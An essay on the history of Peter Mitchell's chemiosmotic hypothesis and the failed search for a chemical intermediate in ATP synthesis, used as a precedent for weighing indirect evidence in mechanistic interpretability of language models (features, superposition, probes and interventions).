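# The Chemiosmotic Hypothesis as a Precedent for Judging Claims About AI Internals

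## What was hidden in the cell, and what is hidden in an AI model

In 1961 the British biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed the chemiosmotic hypothesis, an explanation of how living cells store the energy they get from food or sunlight before they use it. He thought the energy was stored as a difference between the two sides of a membrane, with more protons (hydrogen ions, each with one positive charge) on one side than on the other, and a voltage between the two sides. Most specialists at the time expected the store to be an energy-rich chemical compound and spent years looking for one. By the late 1970s most of them had accepted Mitchell's explanation, and he received the 1978 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But the evidence for the voltage, the main part of the store, was still indirect, and the one attempt to measure it with electrodes had given a different result.

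Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, now make claims such as "this pattern of numbers stands for refusal" or "this model recognised that it was in a test". Many of these claims lack direct confirmation. If biochemists had good reasons to accept Mitchell's hypothesis without it, the same reasons might help in judging these claims. The comparison could also mislead, because the obstacles differ. Most instruments could not reach the inside of a cell's energy-making machinery, whereas a researcher with a copy of an AI model can read every number in it.

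### How a cell makes ATP

Cells carry energy for immediate use in a molecule called ATP (adenosine triphosphate). A cell uses energy to make ATP by joining a phosphate to a smaller molecule, ADP. Splitting the phosphate off releases energy that the cell can use. Animals make most of their ATP in mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell with two membranes, the inner one full of folds. *A possible history of the field*, which Gilbert and Mulkay pieced together from interviews with 34 of the scientists involved, outlines what biochemists knew by the early 1950s. A chain of chemical reactions runs through the inner membrane, and the making of ATP seemed to accompany these reactions.

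Proteins in the chain pass electrons from food along the membrane, one protein to the next, until oxygen takes them up. This process, called electron transport, releases energy. Chloroplasts, the green bodies in plant cells, have a similar chain in which light drives the electrons. ATP synthase, an enzyme in the same membrane as the chain, makes the ATP. In his Nobel lecture, *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences*, Mitchell (1978) estimated that organisms that use oxygen get some 95% of their energy through the mitochondrial version.

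Nobody knew how the energy got from the electrons to the ATP. Something had to hold it in between, and biochemists called it the intermediate. One clue came from uncouplers, substances that stop ATP from forming but let electron transport continue, often at full speed. Electron transport still releases energy, but the energy never reaches the ATP, so an uncoupler must be interfering with whatever lies between the two.

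There were two main hypotheses about the intermediate that links electron transport to ATP production. In the chemical hypothesis, which the biochemist E. C. Slater set out in 1953, the intermediate is an energy-rich compound. In Mitchell's chemiosmotic hypothesis, electron transport pumps protons across a closed membrane, and the intermediate is the resulting difference in protons and charge. The protons then drive the ATP-making enzyme as they flow back through it.

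Mitchell's hypothesis requires a closed membrane, because a leak would destroy the difference between its two sides. A chemical intermediate, by contrast, could work in solution, and one scientist who spoke to Gilbert and Mulkay remembered that everybody expected to find the missing factor and then reproduce the whole process in a test tube. Many uncouplers were known to carry ions across membranes. That is what uncouplers should do if Mitchell was right, but supporters of a chemical intermediate had trouble explaining why it should matter.

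### The proton-motive force

Two things pull a proton across a membrane. One is the voltage, since a positive charge moves towards the negative side. The other is the difference in concentration, since protons tend to spread from where there are many to where there are few. The proton-motive force, Δp, adds the two together in millivolts:

Δp = Δψ − ZΔpH

Δψ is the voltage and ΔpH the difference in pH, both measured as inside minus outside. Z converts pH units into millivolts and equals 2.303RT/F, where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the Faraday constant (the charge on a mole of protons). Mitchell gave its value as near 60 mV at 25 °C. The minus sign is there because a higher pH means fewer protons.

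Take a mitochondrion that is busy respiring, with the figures in Macmillan's *The Proton-Motive Force in Mitochondria Is Due Largely to a Voltage Gradient*, a page from a cell biology textbook. The inside is 160 mV more negative than the outside, so Δψ is −160 mV. The pH inside is about one unit higher, which means a tenth as many protons for the same volume, so ΔpH is +1. Then

Δp = −160 − (60 × 1) = −220 mV.

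The negative result means that the force on protons points inwards. Both terms contribute in that direction, because the inside is negative and has fewer protons. For a mole of protons, 220 mV comes to about 21 kilojoules. Getting the sign of the pH term wrong gives −100 mV, less than half the correct force. Confusion over signs is common because papers do not all subtract in the same direction. *The Proton in Biochemistry* uses inside minus outside for both terms, as above, while *Electrometric and Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Measurements* uses outside minus inside for pH and so has a plus sign between the terms.

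In this example the voltage makes up 73% of the total, but the split varies. *Biochemistry Online* gives −140 mV and 1.4 pH units as typical for mitochondria, which works out at −224 mV, almost the same total with a larger share from pH. In chloroplasts, pH contributes most of the total. Protons collect inside closed sacs, and *Electrometric and Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Measurements* reports a pH difference of at least 1.0 to 1.5 units (60 to 90 mV) and a steady voltage usually below 20 mV. The pull on each proton is weaker than in a mitochondrion, so a chloroplast has to let more protons through for each ATP, at least four or five according to the same paper.

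The difference comes from other ions. The inner membrane of a mitochondrion lets very few of them through, so nothing replaces the positive charge that each proton carries out. The voltage climbs quickly and soon makes it hard to push out more protons, so the pH difference never gets large. Where other ions can cross, they cancel the charge, and many more protons can accumulate. Even in chloroplasts, the split between voltage and pH difference depends on how fast those other ions move. The voltage can stay relatively large when they move slowly, according to *Proton motive force partitioning links energy and redox balance to photoprotection*.

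A pH measurement therefore detects most of the stored energy in a chloroplast but only about a quarter of it in a mitochondrion.

### Protons recorded, voltage inferred

By the mid-1960s researchers had recorded the movement of protons with pH electrodes, which are ordinary laboratory instruments. In the obituary *Peter Mitchell*, Crofts (1992), who was working on mitochondria as a doctoral student in Cambridge at the time, lists results obtained before 1965. They include the proton measurements that Mitchell and Jennifer Moyle made after giving a pulse of oxygen, and the uptake of protons by chloroplasts in André Jagendorf's laboratory. The leaders of the field took about ten more years to accept the chemiosmotic hypothesis, and did so grudgingly.

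The first signals did not impress everyone. One scientist told Gilbert and Mulkay that a collaborator had visited Mitchell before the 1961 paper came out and found him watching the needle of a pH meter. Mitchell said the needle moved, but the collaborator could not see it move. The scientist and the collaborator laughed about it and decided that Mitchell was a bit mad.

After the electrode measurements, there was still no direct confirmation of the membrane voltage, which is the larger part of the force in mitochondria, or of the transfer of energy from the pump to the ATP-making enzyme. An electrode in the surrounding liquid can show that protons come out when electrons flow, but not that the same protons make ATP on their way back in. A believer in a chemical intermediate could accept every reading and still argue that the cell uses some of its energy-rich compound to pump protons, perhaps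 to move other substances, and the rest to make ATP.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the predictions are good, and after that the weights stay fixed. Nobody writes the rules for making these predictions by hand. When somebody runs the model on a text, the computer combines the text with the weights in a long series of steps. The numbers it produces along the way, called activations, are different for every text.

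The bookkeeping is quite simple in a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, present it as a running total. Each fragment of the text has a list of numbers, h. Each layer of the network takes the list, computes something from it and adds the result:

h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

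The attention part brings in information from other places in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at one place. After the last layer, the list is the sum of its starting values and everything the layers added.

A researcher who has the model can save all of these numbers and rerun the same text as often as needed. Biochemists in the 1960s had no comparable access to the cell. But the model's numbers have no labels, and labeling them has proved hard.

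A network's representations of concepts do not match the parts that engineers built into it. Researchers hoped that each neuron (one position in a list of activations) would stand for one concept, but many respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Some neurons may stand for just one. Barez and colleagues describe such a neuron, whose value is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which pushes the output towards blue things when a researcher turns it up. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report that attention heads, the larger units that make up the attention part, also respond to several unrelated concepts, and cite evidence that a single representation can spread over several layers.

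One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model packs more concepts into a list than the list has numbers. A toy case makes the idea clearer. Suppose that there are two numbers and three concepts, and that each concept has its own direction:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three arrows at equal angles. Someone who looks only at the first number and finds −0.5 cannot tell B from C. Both numbers together identify the concept, as long as only one is present. If all three are present at equal strength, they add up to (0, 0), the same reading as when none is present. So the packing works only if few concepts are active at a time. It also assumes that the reader already knows the three directions, which in a real model have to be discovered. For large models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which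 neurons responded to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

For these reasons, researchers mostly look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to represent one concept. The pattern is very often a direction, like A, B or C. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results.

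There is no agreed definition of a feature, and the choice of definition affects how much someone claims by announcing a new one. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict when a concept is present and to have a causal effect on the associated behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of the representation (a direction, or a set of directions) and treats its meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Somebody who announces a new feature in this second sense has claimed almost nothing, whereas under Barez and colleagues' definition they have claimed, among other things, that changing the feature would change what the model does.

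A circuit is a set of connected features or components that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a computation. In a well-known example, two attention heads together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a behaviour across a collection of texts, and others trace how features lead to one particular answer. The two groups are answering different questions, even when they study the same behaviour.

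In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations during a run to see what happens to the output.

### Three meanings of "direct observation"

When people demand direct observation, they may mean detecting the thing itself, measuring a quantity that depends on it, or changing it to see what happens. Evidence of one kind does not provide the others.

In the philosophy paper *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves*, Elder (2024) points out that we can detect something, and so establish that it exists, without seeing it. Green feathers, droppings and a shredded tent may be enough to detect a kea, a New Zealand parrot. The LIGO observatory picked up gravitational waves in 2015. Astronomers had already inferred such waves from the shrinking orbit of a pair of stars, but the LIGO team wanted to call only its own detection direct. Joseph Taylor, one of those astronomers, replied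 that LIGO also relies on long calculations to infer that a wave has passed. Elder thinks the two detections do differ in what one has to trust. LIGO's detection relies mainly on a model of the instrument, which the physicists built and could test by interfering with it. The earlier detection also relies on a model of a distant system that nobody can interfere with.

By that standard, a pH electrode detects protons directly. Activations are even easier to detect, since the researcher reads them straight from the computer. But these are only numbers. To detect a concept among them, the researcher must first decide what would count as one, and that decision relies on assumptions about the model that the researcher cannot check by reading the numbers.

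Researchers usually measure the mitochondrial voltage indirectly, through something that depends on it. Mitochondria are too small to take an electrode, according to Macmillan, so researchers add radioactive potassium and a little valinomycin, a molecule that carries potassium through the membrane. The negative interior attracts the positive potassium ions until the voltage pulling them in balances the concentration difference pushing them out. Potassium is then about 500 times as concentrated inside as outside. The voltage is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, and 59 mV × log₁₀(500) is about 160 mV.

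The calculation assumes that the potassium has reached balance, that only the voltage holds it there, and that it is free in solution. The effect of a false assumption depends on which one it is. If half of the potassium inside were stuck to something, the true ratio would be 250 and the voltage about 141 mV, so the estimate would be off but there would still be a voltage. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, argues that such evidence should generally be judged by the reliability of the method and of the assumptions in the particular case, and that direct observation has no automatic advantage. That seems right. It also means that calling evidence indirect is a weak objection unless the critic says which assumption might be false and how much that would change the result.

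The counterpart in AI research is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from the activations. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing a harmful request. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then information about refusal is available at that layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal. An earlier layer may represent a different concept that affects both the probed layer and the refusal. A false assumption here would do more than shift a number by a tenth or so, because the claim about the layer could be wrong even if the probe were always accurate.

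One can also change the thing and see what follows. This is ordinarily called experiment rather than observation, a divide that *Re-Assessing the Experiment / Observation-Divide* (Boge, 2024) re-examines. It can reveal properties that looking cannot. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Bringing a magnet near reveals the difference.

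Such experiments come in two forms. A necessity test removes the proposed cause to see whether the effect stops, and a sufficiency test supplies the cause by other means to see whether the effect follows. An uncoupler, which lets protons leak through the membrane, can test necessity for Mitchell's hypothesis, provided the leak is its only direct effect. In a language model, a researcher can replace the activations at one layer and count how often the model then refuses. If the count changes, Joshi and colleagues would let the researcher conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the test conditions, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Barez and colleagues add that a direction which steers a model towards refusal may be only one of several structures involved.

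A proviso like the uncoupler's also applies to interventions on a model. Features that point in similar or opposed directions interfere with each other, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes how changing one of them can alter the influence of others, which makes the effect of the change ambiguous. In the toy model above, adding one unit of B to the activations also lowers the reading for A by half a unit, so if the output then changes, either could be the reason.

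## The search for the chemical intermediate, 1953 to 1972

In Slater's hypothesis, a member of the electron transport chain joins to another substance as it passes its electrons on. Some of the energy goes into the bond between them, and breaking that bond later pays for a molecule of ATP. In symbols:

AH₂ + B + C → A~C + BH₂

A~C + ADP + phosphate → A + C + ATP

A and B are neighbours in the chain. In the first step, A transfers two hydrogen atoms (two electrons with their protons) to B and joins to C. The squiggle in A~C marks an energy-rich bond, which releases a lot of energy when it splits. In the second step, A~C splits, ADP and phosphate combine into ATP, and A and C can be used again. Slater proposed that reactions of this kind occur at several points along the chain. Biochemists already knew a number of carriers that could serve as A and B, but nobody knew what C was.

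### The enzyme that served as a model

The scheme copied a reaction that biochemists had just worked out. When a cell breaks down sugar, it makes a little ATP without a membrane or oxygen. The biographical article *Racker, Efraim* describes how Efraim Racker and his technician, Isidore Krimsky, found the mechanism in 1952. A fragment of the sugar reacts with a sulfur group on an enzyme, glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate dehydrogenase. As the fragment loses hydrogen, its link to the sulfur becomes an energy-rich bond called a thioester. Phosphate then replaces the enzyme on the fragment, forming a bond that keeps the energy, and finally moves to ADP to make ATP. The fragment corresponds to A in Slater's scheme and the sulfur group to C.

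This was the first documented mechanism of ATP production, so it was the obvious one to copy. A scientist who had worked on the sugar enzyme told Gilbert and Mulkay that he used to eat lunch every day with the colleague who later proposed the chemical hypothesis. On hearing about the thioester, the colleague immediately asked why the mitochondrion should not use the same mechanism.

Researchers also knew from the analogy what to look for. The compound should form while electrons flowed and turn ADP and phosphate into ATP once the flow stopped. It should build up in mitochondria that had food and oxygen but no ADP, since nothing would be using it, and an uncoupler should make it disappear. If it behaved like the thioester, it should also work outside the membrane.

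In the 1940s David Keilin and Edward Hartree found that any preparation that could still use oxygen to make ATP also contained solid bits of the cell. Bechtel writes in *Green, David Ezra* that many biochemists considered this a nuisance. By 1951 the American biochemist David Green was arguing that the enzymes of respiration, unlike those of sugar breakdown, belonged to an organised structure and behaved differently outside it. Most of his colleagues were extremely sceptical, partly because he had given the structure a name of his own and partly because they thought his preparations were crude.

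### Claims and retractions

None of the claims to have found the intermediate lasted. Allchin counts sixteen of them in *To Err is Science*, a talk about how scientists discover their mistakes. Scorzato, citing an earlier paper by Allchin, gives at least seventeen between 1956 and 1972 in *The oxidative phosphorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*.

Some candidates were closer to proposals than to discoveries. Researchers took a reaction that worked with model chemicals and suggested that a similar molecule did the same job in the cell, but it did not. Other researchers had extracts that did produce ATP, but by another route. Gifford Pinchot's candidate, for example, was a "coupling factor", which the process needed but which did not itself carry the energy. D. Rao Sanadi defended another candidate for five years before it proved to be a coupling factor that Racker had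 already identified.

The most promising claim came from Paul Boyer, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the enzyme that makes ATP. Boyer gave his preparations radioactive phosphate and found that it had bound to the amino acid histidine in a protein, forming phosphohistidine. He checked the result for the mistakes earlier researchers had made and published it in *Science* in 1963, and the field was enthusiastic despite his cautious language.

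Boyer then found phosphohistidine in the bacterium *E. coli*, where it was part of a different process, the citric acid cycle. This series of reactions breaks down food and supplies the chain with electrons, and one of its enzymes also makes a small amount of ATP or a closely related molecule. Mitochondria run the same cycle, and when Boyer separated his mitochondrial material further, he found that the phosphohistidine there came from that enzyme too. He had found an energy-rich intermediate in mitochondria, but it helped make the citric acid cycle's small share of ATP, not the ATP he was trying to explain. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Boyer lists phosphohistidine among his discoveries.

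Perlgut and Wainio then proposed a related compound that contained iodine. Another laboratory repeated their experiment and got the same result, which would normally count as support. But it also ran an extra control, which showed that the radioactive signal came from iodine left behind because the original laboratory had not rinsed its preparation properly. Allchin points out that researchers could reproduce nearly all the mistaken results he discusses. Repeating an experiment can confirm that a signal exists, but if both laboratories leave out the same control, they will misread it in the same way.

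At least one claim was fraudulent. Between 1962 and 1965 George Webster, who worked with Green's laboratory in Wisconsin, published a series of papers proposing an intermediate called Reduced Cytochrome c Coupling Factor. The results disagreed with Racker's, and Racker tried to repeat them. At first he noticed only errors in how Webster had measured ATP. Eventually he and two colleagues went to Wisconsin, where Webster's methods failed on samples the visitors had prepared. When Racker asked for the notebooks, Webster admitted he had made up the data, according to *Racker, Efraim*.

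Many of Gilbert and Mulkay's interviewees remembered a similar affair. In their version, a researcher told his laboratory director that he had identified an intermediate, and the director announced it at a conference. The director had to retract the claim when the researcher could not repeat the experiments under supervision. The book uses pseudonyms throughout, and neither it nor the biographical article connects the two accounts.

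The affair had effects beyond one laboratory. One scientist, then a postdoctoral researcher, had spent most of three years working on this kind of system, trying to show that a proposed enzyme acted specifically on one member of the chain, as others had reported. He never managed to show it, and he came away not believing half of what people published. Another interviewee thought the scandal tempted people to become more careless, because established scientists had invested so much that they were desperate for a breakthrough.

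### When a failed search counts

Allchin points out that each of the seventeen mistaken claims concerned a particular candidate, so the mistakes left the evidence for *some* intermediate untouched. The iodine mistake, for example, showed that one laboratory had not rinsed its samples, but it had no bearing on whether some other compound existed. In *How Do You Falsify a Question?*, Allchin (1992) goes further and treats the dispute as one over which questions to ask, which no single crucial experiment could settle.

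A search that finds nothing can still be evidence, if it would probably have succeeded had the compound existed. Suppose that each search has a chance *d* of finding a compound that is really there, and that the searches are independent. After *n* failures,

odds that it exists = earlier odds × (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose a biochemist is 90% confident that the intermediate exists, which is odds of 9 to 1, and each search has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. Ten failures multiply the odds by about 0.11, which lowers the biochemist's confidence to 49%. These numbers are invented, but they show that repeated failures should lower confidence considerably, even when each search is rather poor.

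Repeated failures are much weaker evidence if one obstacle could have caused them all. Suppose the same biochemist thinks that, if the compound exists, there is an even chance that it always falls apart during extraction. Then ten failures lower confidence only to 83%, and a thousand more would never bring it below 81%. Someone who believes in the compound can reason correctly in this way and still believe in it. But by then the search is no longer a test of whether the compound exists, and anyone who wants to know has to try something else.

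Scorzato argues that each well-conducted search that fails to find the compound forces defenders of the chemical hypothesis to add another assumption about why it did not show up, which makes the hypothesis harder to justify. That is true if the failures need different explanations. But one good explanation can cover any number of failures, and then how much it weakens the hypothesis matters more than how many failures there were. Three explanations were available, and they weakened the hypothesis to different degrees.

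The easiest explanation for the failed extractions was that the compound is unstable. They rule out only a compound that survives extraction, and many real molecules do not. But this one would still have to last long enough in the cell to meet ADP and phosphate. An enzyme could protect it by binding it, as the sugar enzyme binds its thioester. In that case researchers should look for a protein with something attached, and Boyer had looked for one.

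Another explanation for the failure to find the intermediate was scarcity. If the carrier itself is rare, a chemist could easily miss it, and this explanation requires few further assumptions. If the carrier is common but hardly any of it is in the energy-rich form, the bond must be stronger, because the push towards ATP depends on both the strength of the bond and the ratio of A~C to plain A. Each tenfold drop in that ratio requires a bond about 5.7 kilojoules per mole stronger to give the same push. If one carrier in a thousand holds energy, instead of half of them, the bond needs an extra 17 kilojoules per mole. There was not much room for a stronger bond. The standard figure for ATP is about 30 kilojoules per mole, and in a 1971 list of problems that Scorzato reprints, Slater himself called a compound yielding 17 kilocalories per mole (71 kilojoules) unlikely.

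The excuse that the compound was bound to the membrane explained why nobody could get it into solution, and it fit what Keilin and Hartree saw. It also damaged the hypothesis more than any other excuse, because the thioester that had made the hypothesis plausible needs no membrane. Defenders who used this excuse had to explain what the membrane was for. They could say, for example, that it held the enzymes in place. That may have been true, but nothing in the original hypothesis gave any reason to expect it.

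### The case for carrying on

Defenders of the chemical intermediate could say that they had been looking for something without knowing what it was. One scientist told Gilbert and Mulkay that he described the search to undergraduates as looking through a haystack for an unknown object, and that he thought the people who had failed could be forgiven.

They could also point to what they had found during the search. Another interviewee credited the chemical hypothesis with a "masterful analysis" of which carriers the chain contained and how the balance between them changed when someone added ATP. He argued that scientists whose theory kept producing results like these had no grounds for abandoning it, although he added that their careers also depended on it.

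Researchers in Green's laboratory discovered coenzyme Q, a small molecule that carries electrons inside the membrane. They also separated the electron transport chain into four large complexes and by 1962 had recombined them so that electrons again travelled all the way to oxygen. In New York, Racker's group shook mitochondria apart and added the soluble pieces back one at a time to see which restored a function. The first piece they identified, F1, turned out to be the main part of ATP synthase and the site where ATP forms. According to Bechtel, Green had guessed that the knobs visible on the membrane under an electron microscope contained the electron transport chain. Racker and his colleagues showed that the knobs contained ATP synthase instead.

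These results have lasted, and they were a good reason to continue the research, but a weaker reason to believe in A~C. They established how electrons travel and which enzyme makes ATP, and Mitchell's hypothesis needs both findings too. The effect of added ATP on the carriers suggests that energy can flow backwards from ATP into the chain, but this requires only that something connects the two, which could be a compound or a difference in protons.

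Many biochemists accepted Slater's intermediate without direct confirmation, as most later did with Mitchell's. Those who accepted Slater's had a sound precedent and a productive research programme, but they were wrong about the compound.

From the early 1960s, some defenders, including Boyer, Slater and Green, suggested instead that the energy might pass through direct contact between proteins, for instance as a strained shape in one of them. In his Nobel lecture, Mitchell, who was not a neutral observer, described this as only a minor broadening of the old idea, but it was a bigger concession than that. Nobody can purify a strained shape, so the failed searches did not count against the new version, but its supporters had to give up the energy-rich compound that the sugar enzyme had made plausible.

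The search for a compound continued into the 1970s. Painter and Hunter published one claim in 1970, the only one of Allchin's cases in which other researchers could not reproduce the mistaken result. In 1972 the biochemist G. F. Azzone published a paper on how ATP is made, subtitled "A History of Unsuccessful Attempts".

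## Mitchell's proposal of 1961

Eleven years before Azzone's paper, Mitchell (1961) argued in the *Nature* paper *Coupling of Phosphorylation to Electron and Hydrogen Transfer* that biochemists could not identify the energy-rich compounds because "these intermediates do not exist". He was 40, ran a small research unit in the zoology department at Edinburgh, and had worked mainly on bacteria.

In Mitchell's alternative, an enzyme joins phosphate to ADP by removing water as a proton (H⁺) and a hydroxyl ion (OH⁻). The same enzyme can add the water back and split the ATP, so biochemists called it an ATPase. In an ordinary solution, splitting is strongly favoured. Mitchell proposed that the enzyme sits in a membrane with acid on one side and alkali on the other, and that hydroxyl ions can leave it only towards the acid and protons only towards the alkali. On each side, the departing ions combine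 with the plentiful ions of opposite charge to form water, so few return to the enzyme and the reaction runs towards ATP. Electron transport maintains the difference in acidity by producing protons on one side of the membrane and hydroxyl ions on the other.

Mitchell also worked out how large the difference had to be. With phosphate at 0.01 molar, a typical level in a cell,

[ATP]/[ADP] ≈ 10⁻⁷ × [H⁺]₁/[H⁺]₂

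Side 1 is the acid side and side 2 the alkaline one. The brackets around H⁺ stand for electrochemical activity, which depends on both concentration and voltage. If this activity is the same on both sides, there is one ATP for every ten million ADP. For ATP and ADP to be present in equal amounts, the ratio on the right has to be ten million, or seven factors of ten. Each factor takes one pH unit or 60 mV, so the total is 420 mV. Mitchell's example was two pH units plus 300 mV. Electrons that pass from succinate, a product of the breakdown of food, to oxygen drop through about 750 mV, so the chain releases enough energy to create this difference.

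### Six awkward facts

Mitchell began the paper with six facts that biochemists generally admitted were hard to reconcile with the chemical hypothesis. Crofts remembers such difficulties as "niggling" and thinks the leading laboratories must have considered them secondary.

The uncouplers were probably the most awkward problem for the chemical hypothesis. Dinitrophenol, dicoumarol, salicylate and azide have no obvious chemical feature in common, yet all of them uncoupled at each of the three points where the chain was supposed to form an energy-rich compound. Defenders of the hypothesis had to explain how such different substances could all destroy the same compounds. Mitchell suggested that uncouplers dissolve in the fatty part of the membrane and let protons and charge through. Dinitrophenol, for example, is a weak acid, so it can pick up a proton on one side of the membrane, cross, release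 the proton on the other side and return to pick up another. If this explanation is right, uncouplers should make a membrane leak protons even if it contains no enzymes.

The hypothesis required a membrane, but one result seemed to contradict this. Researchers had treated mitochondria with digitonin, a detergent, and obtained particles that still made ATP, and some concluded that the process needs no membrane. Mitchell replied that the particles contained a lot of fat and might well be leaky membranes. He had no proof, and his reply resembles the excuses that defenders of the chemical hypothesis made for their missing compound. But his claim was easier to check, because an experimenter can find out whether a particle encloses a space.

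Mitchell counted the failure to find the compound as a third fact in his favour. This failure is evidence against the chemical hypothesis, but it supports Mitchell's hypothesis no more than the others that don't require such a compound.

Mitochondria also swelled and shrank as they worked, as might be expected if they were moving ions across a membrane. The tightness of the coupling varied too. In some preparations, electron transport hardly slowed when the ADP ran out, although the yield of ATP per oxygen was about normal. This is hard to explain if a reaction with fixed proportions links the chain to ATP synthesis. A small proton leak could explain it, because the leak would matter most when the ATPase was idle and very little when most of the protons were going through the enzyme. The sixth fact concerned ATP added from outside, and Mitchell's explanation of it later met difficulties.

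### Four postulates and how to refute them

Mitchell ended the paper by listing three parts for experimenters to study separately: the enzyme, the chain and the membrane. He had also assumed that the membrane contains carriers for other ions, and he counted this assumption as a fourth postulate in his Nobel lecture. Brown and Simcock (2011) also count it as a postulate in *Half a century of the chemiosmotic hypothesis and the practice of science*.

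The enzyme that makes ATP has to move protons. When it splits ATP, it should push a fixed number of them across the membrane, and when enough protons flow back through it, it should make ATP. An experimenter could refute this by sealing the enzyme into a closed membrane and finding that it split ATP without moving any protons. Setting up a large enough proton difference without electron transport and getting no ATP would be just as damaging.

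The electron transport chain also has to move protons in the same direction as the enzyme does when it splits ATP. The two then work against each other, and if the chain pushes harder, it forces the enzyme to run in reverse and make ATP. If they pushed in opposite directions, the chain would help the enzyme split ATP. The postulate would fail if electrons flowed along the chain in a closed membrane and no protons crossed, or if the chain and the enzyme pushed protons in opposite directions.

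The hypothesis requires a closed membrane that protons can hardly cross except through the proteins. According to the biographical article *Mitchell, Peter Dennis*, this was a new suggestion and most biochemists thought it unlikely. Researchers could easily try to disprove it by adding acid to the liquid outside and checking whether the inside became acidic at once, or by looking for a preparation that used electron transport to make ATP without a closed membrane.

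The carriers exchange other substances for protons, for example one potassium ion for one proton. Without them, Mitchell's 420 mV would have to come mainly from a pH difference of about seven units. If one side were at pH 7, the other would be at pH 0, as acidic as molar hydrochloric acid. The exchange keeps the pH difference small, so most of the force can be a voltage. In Brown and Simcock's version, the carriers also let food molecules through and stop the mitochondrion from swelling. This postulate is the hardest to refute, because failing to find one carrier does not exclude the others. The clearest counterexample would be a mitochondrion that kept up a large voltage, took in what it needed and held its volume steady without exchanging anything for protons.

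Even if all four postulates were true, the protons might carry too little energy to account for the ATP. Researchers therefore had to measure the force driving the protons as well as their movement.

### Bacteria, plants and the stomach

Mitchell came to the problem by studying how substances get into cells. In his Nobel lecture he described his interest in energy metabolism as "relatively subsidiary". In the early 1950s he was studying how staphylococci take up phosphate. He found that the bacterial membrane swaps phosphate for arsenate, a similar ion, in a tightly linked exchange, and that some chemicals that block enzymes also block the swap. He concluded that the carriers in the membrane work much like enzymes. With Jennifer Moyle he also found that the membrane contains part of the electron transport chain.

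He then developed the idea that an enzyme could take in a chemical group on one side of a membrane and release it on the other, so that the reaction itself would transport the group. The biographical article traces the word "chemiosmotic" to a paper he gave on this in 1959. In Stockholm in 1960, he discussed an enzyme in the bacterial membrane that splits phosphate from a sugar. He suggested that a difference in protons could make the enzyme run backwards, and that cells might make ATP in the same way.

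*The Philosophical Origins of Mitchell's Chemiosmotic Concepts* (Prebble, 2001) traces the idea back even further, to a philosophical system that Mitchell set out in his first doctoral thesis at Cambridge. His examiners rejected the thesis. One of them was A. G. Ogston, whose work Mitchell later cited as a forerunner of the hypothesis.

Mitchell acknowledged in the 1961 paper that others had already thought of a proton-moving chain. More than 20 years earlier Henrik Lundegårdh, a Swedish plant physiologist, had proposed that the chain lies across a membrane, so that electrons cross in one direction and protons appear on the side the electrons leave. Robert Davies and Ogston developed the idea in 1950 to explain how the stomach lining and other tissues secrete ions. Davies had also speculated that a pH difference might somehow help to make ATP. Rutherford Robertson, who worked on plants, reviewed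 the subject in 1960. The biographical article identifies two parts of Mitchell's proposal as new, the proton-tight membrane and the way protons would drive the ATPase in reverse. Both had less evidence behind them than the rest of the proposal.

### The dispute with Williams

R. J. P. Williams, a chemist at Oxford, published a proton hypothesis in January 1961, before Mitchell did. He had submitted the paper in August 1960. Like Mitchell, he proposed that electron transport supplies protons that drive ATP synthesis, without an energy-rich intermediate compound. But in his hypothesis the protons stayed inside the membrane, away from water.

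Quaroni (2025), in *Proton Flows, Proton Gradients and Subcellular Architecture in Biological Energy Conversion*, compares the two models. In Mitchell's, the protons mix with the water on either side of the membrane, and any ATPase in the same membrane can use them. In Williams's, they travel directly from the protein that releases them to the protein that uses them, so the membrane does not need to enclose anything. Williams later objected that a bacterium releasing protons into the surrounding water would be diluting them in something like the Pacific Ocean. The objection is weaker against a voltage, which depends on the charge separated across the membrane, not on the volume of water outside. Quaroni also points out that Mitchell's model, unlike Williams's, came with an equation that people could test immediately.

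Mitchell wrote to Williams on 24 February 1961, partly to find out how similar their ideas were. He decided they were different, and his *Nature* paper mentions neither Williams's article nor the letters. Williams never accepted this. In *Mitchell and Proticity*, a letter to a magazine, he wrote that Mitchell's hypothesis was "in the literature and letters to him" before Mitchell published anything on the subject. He said he had described to Mitchell how protons might act either within a membrane or across it, and that Mitchell had never acknowledged his work or Davies's.

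Williams published the idea that protons link the chain to ATP before Mitchell did. But Mitchell had outlined the proton-driven ATPase in Stockholm in 1960, and he submitted a summary of the whole scheme in mid-February, before the first letter. Historians who later read the letters judged Mitchell's proposal original and found that Williams had considered something like it before the correspondence and rejected it. The complaint about Davies is partly wrong, because the *Nature* paper cites his work with Ogston. Mitchell's silence about Williams is harder to excuse, since he knew of Williams's article and thought it close enough to his own idea to write and ask him about it.

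### The first guesses

In his Nobel lecture Mitchell said that in 1961 his postulates were "almost entirely hypothetical and experimentally unexplored". Prebble finds that the three central ones had no experimental support. Mitchell had begun preliminary experiments in the autumn of 1960, which suggested that bacterial membranes hold protons back, but he did not report them in his 1961 paper.

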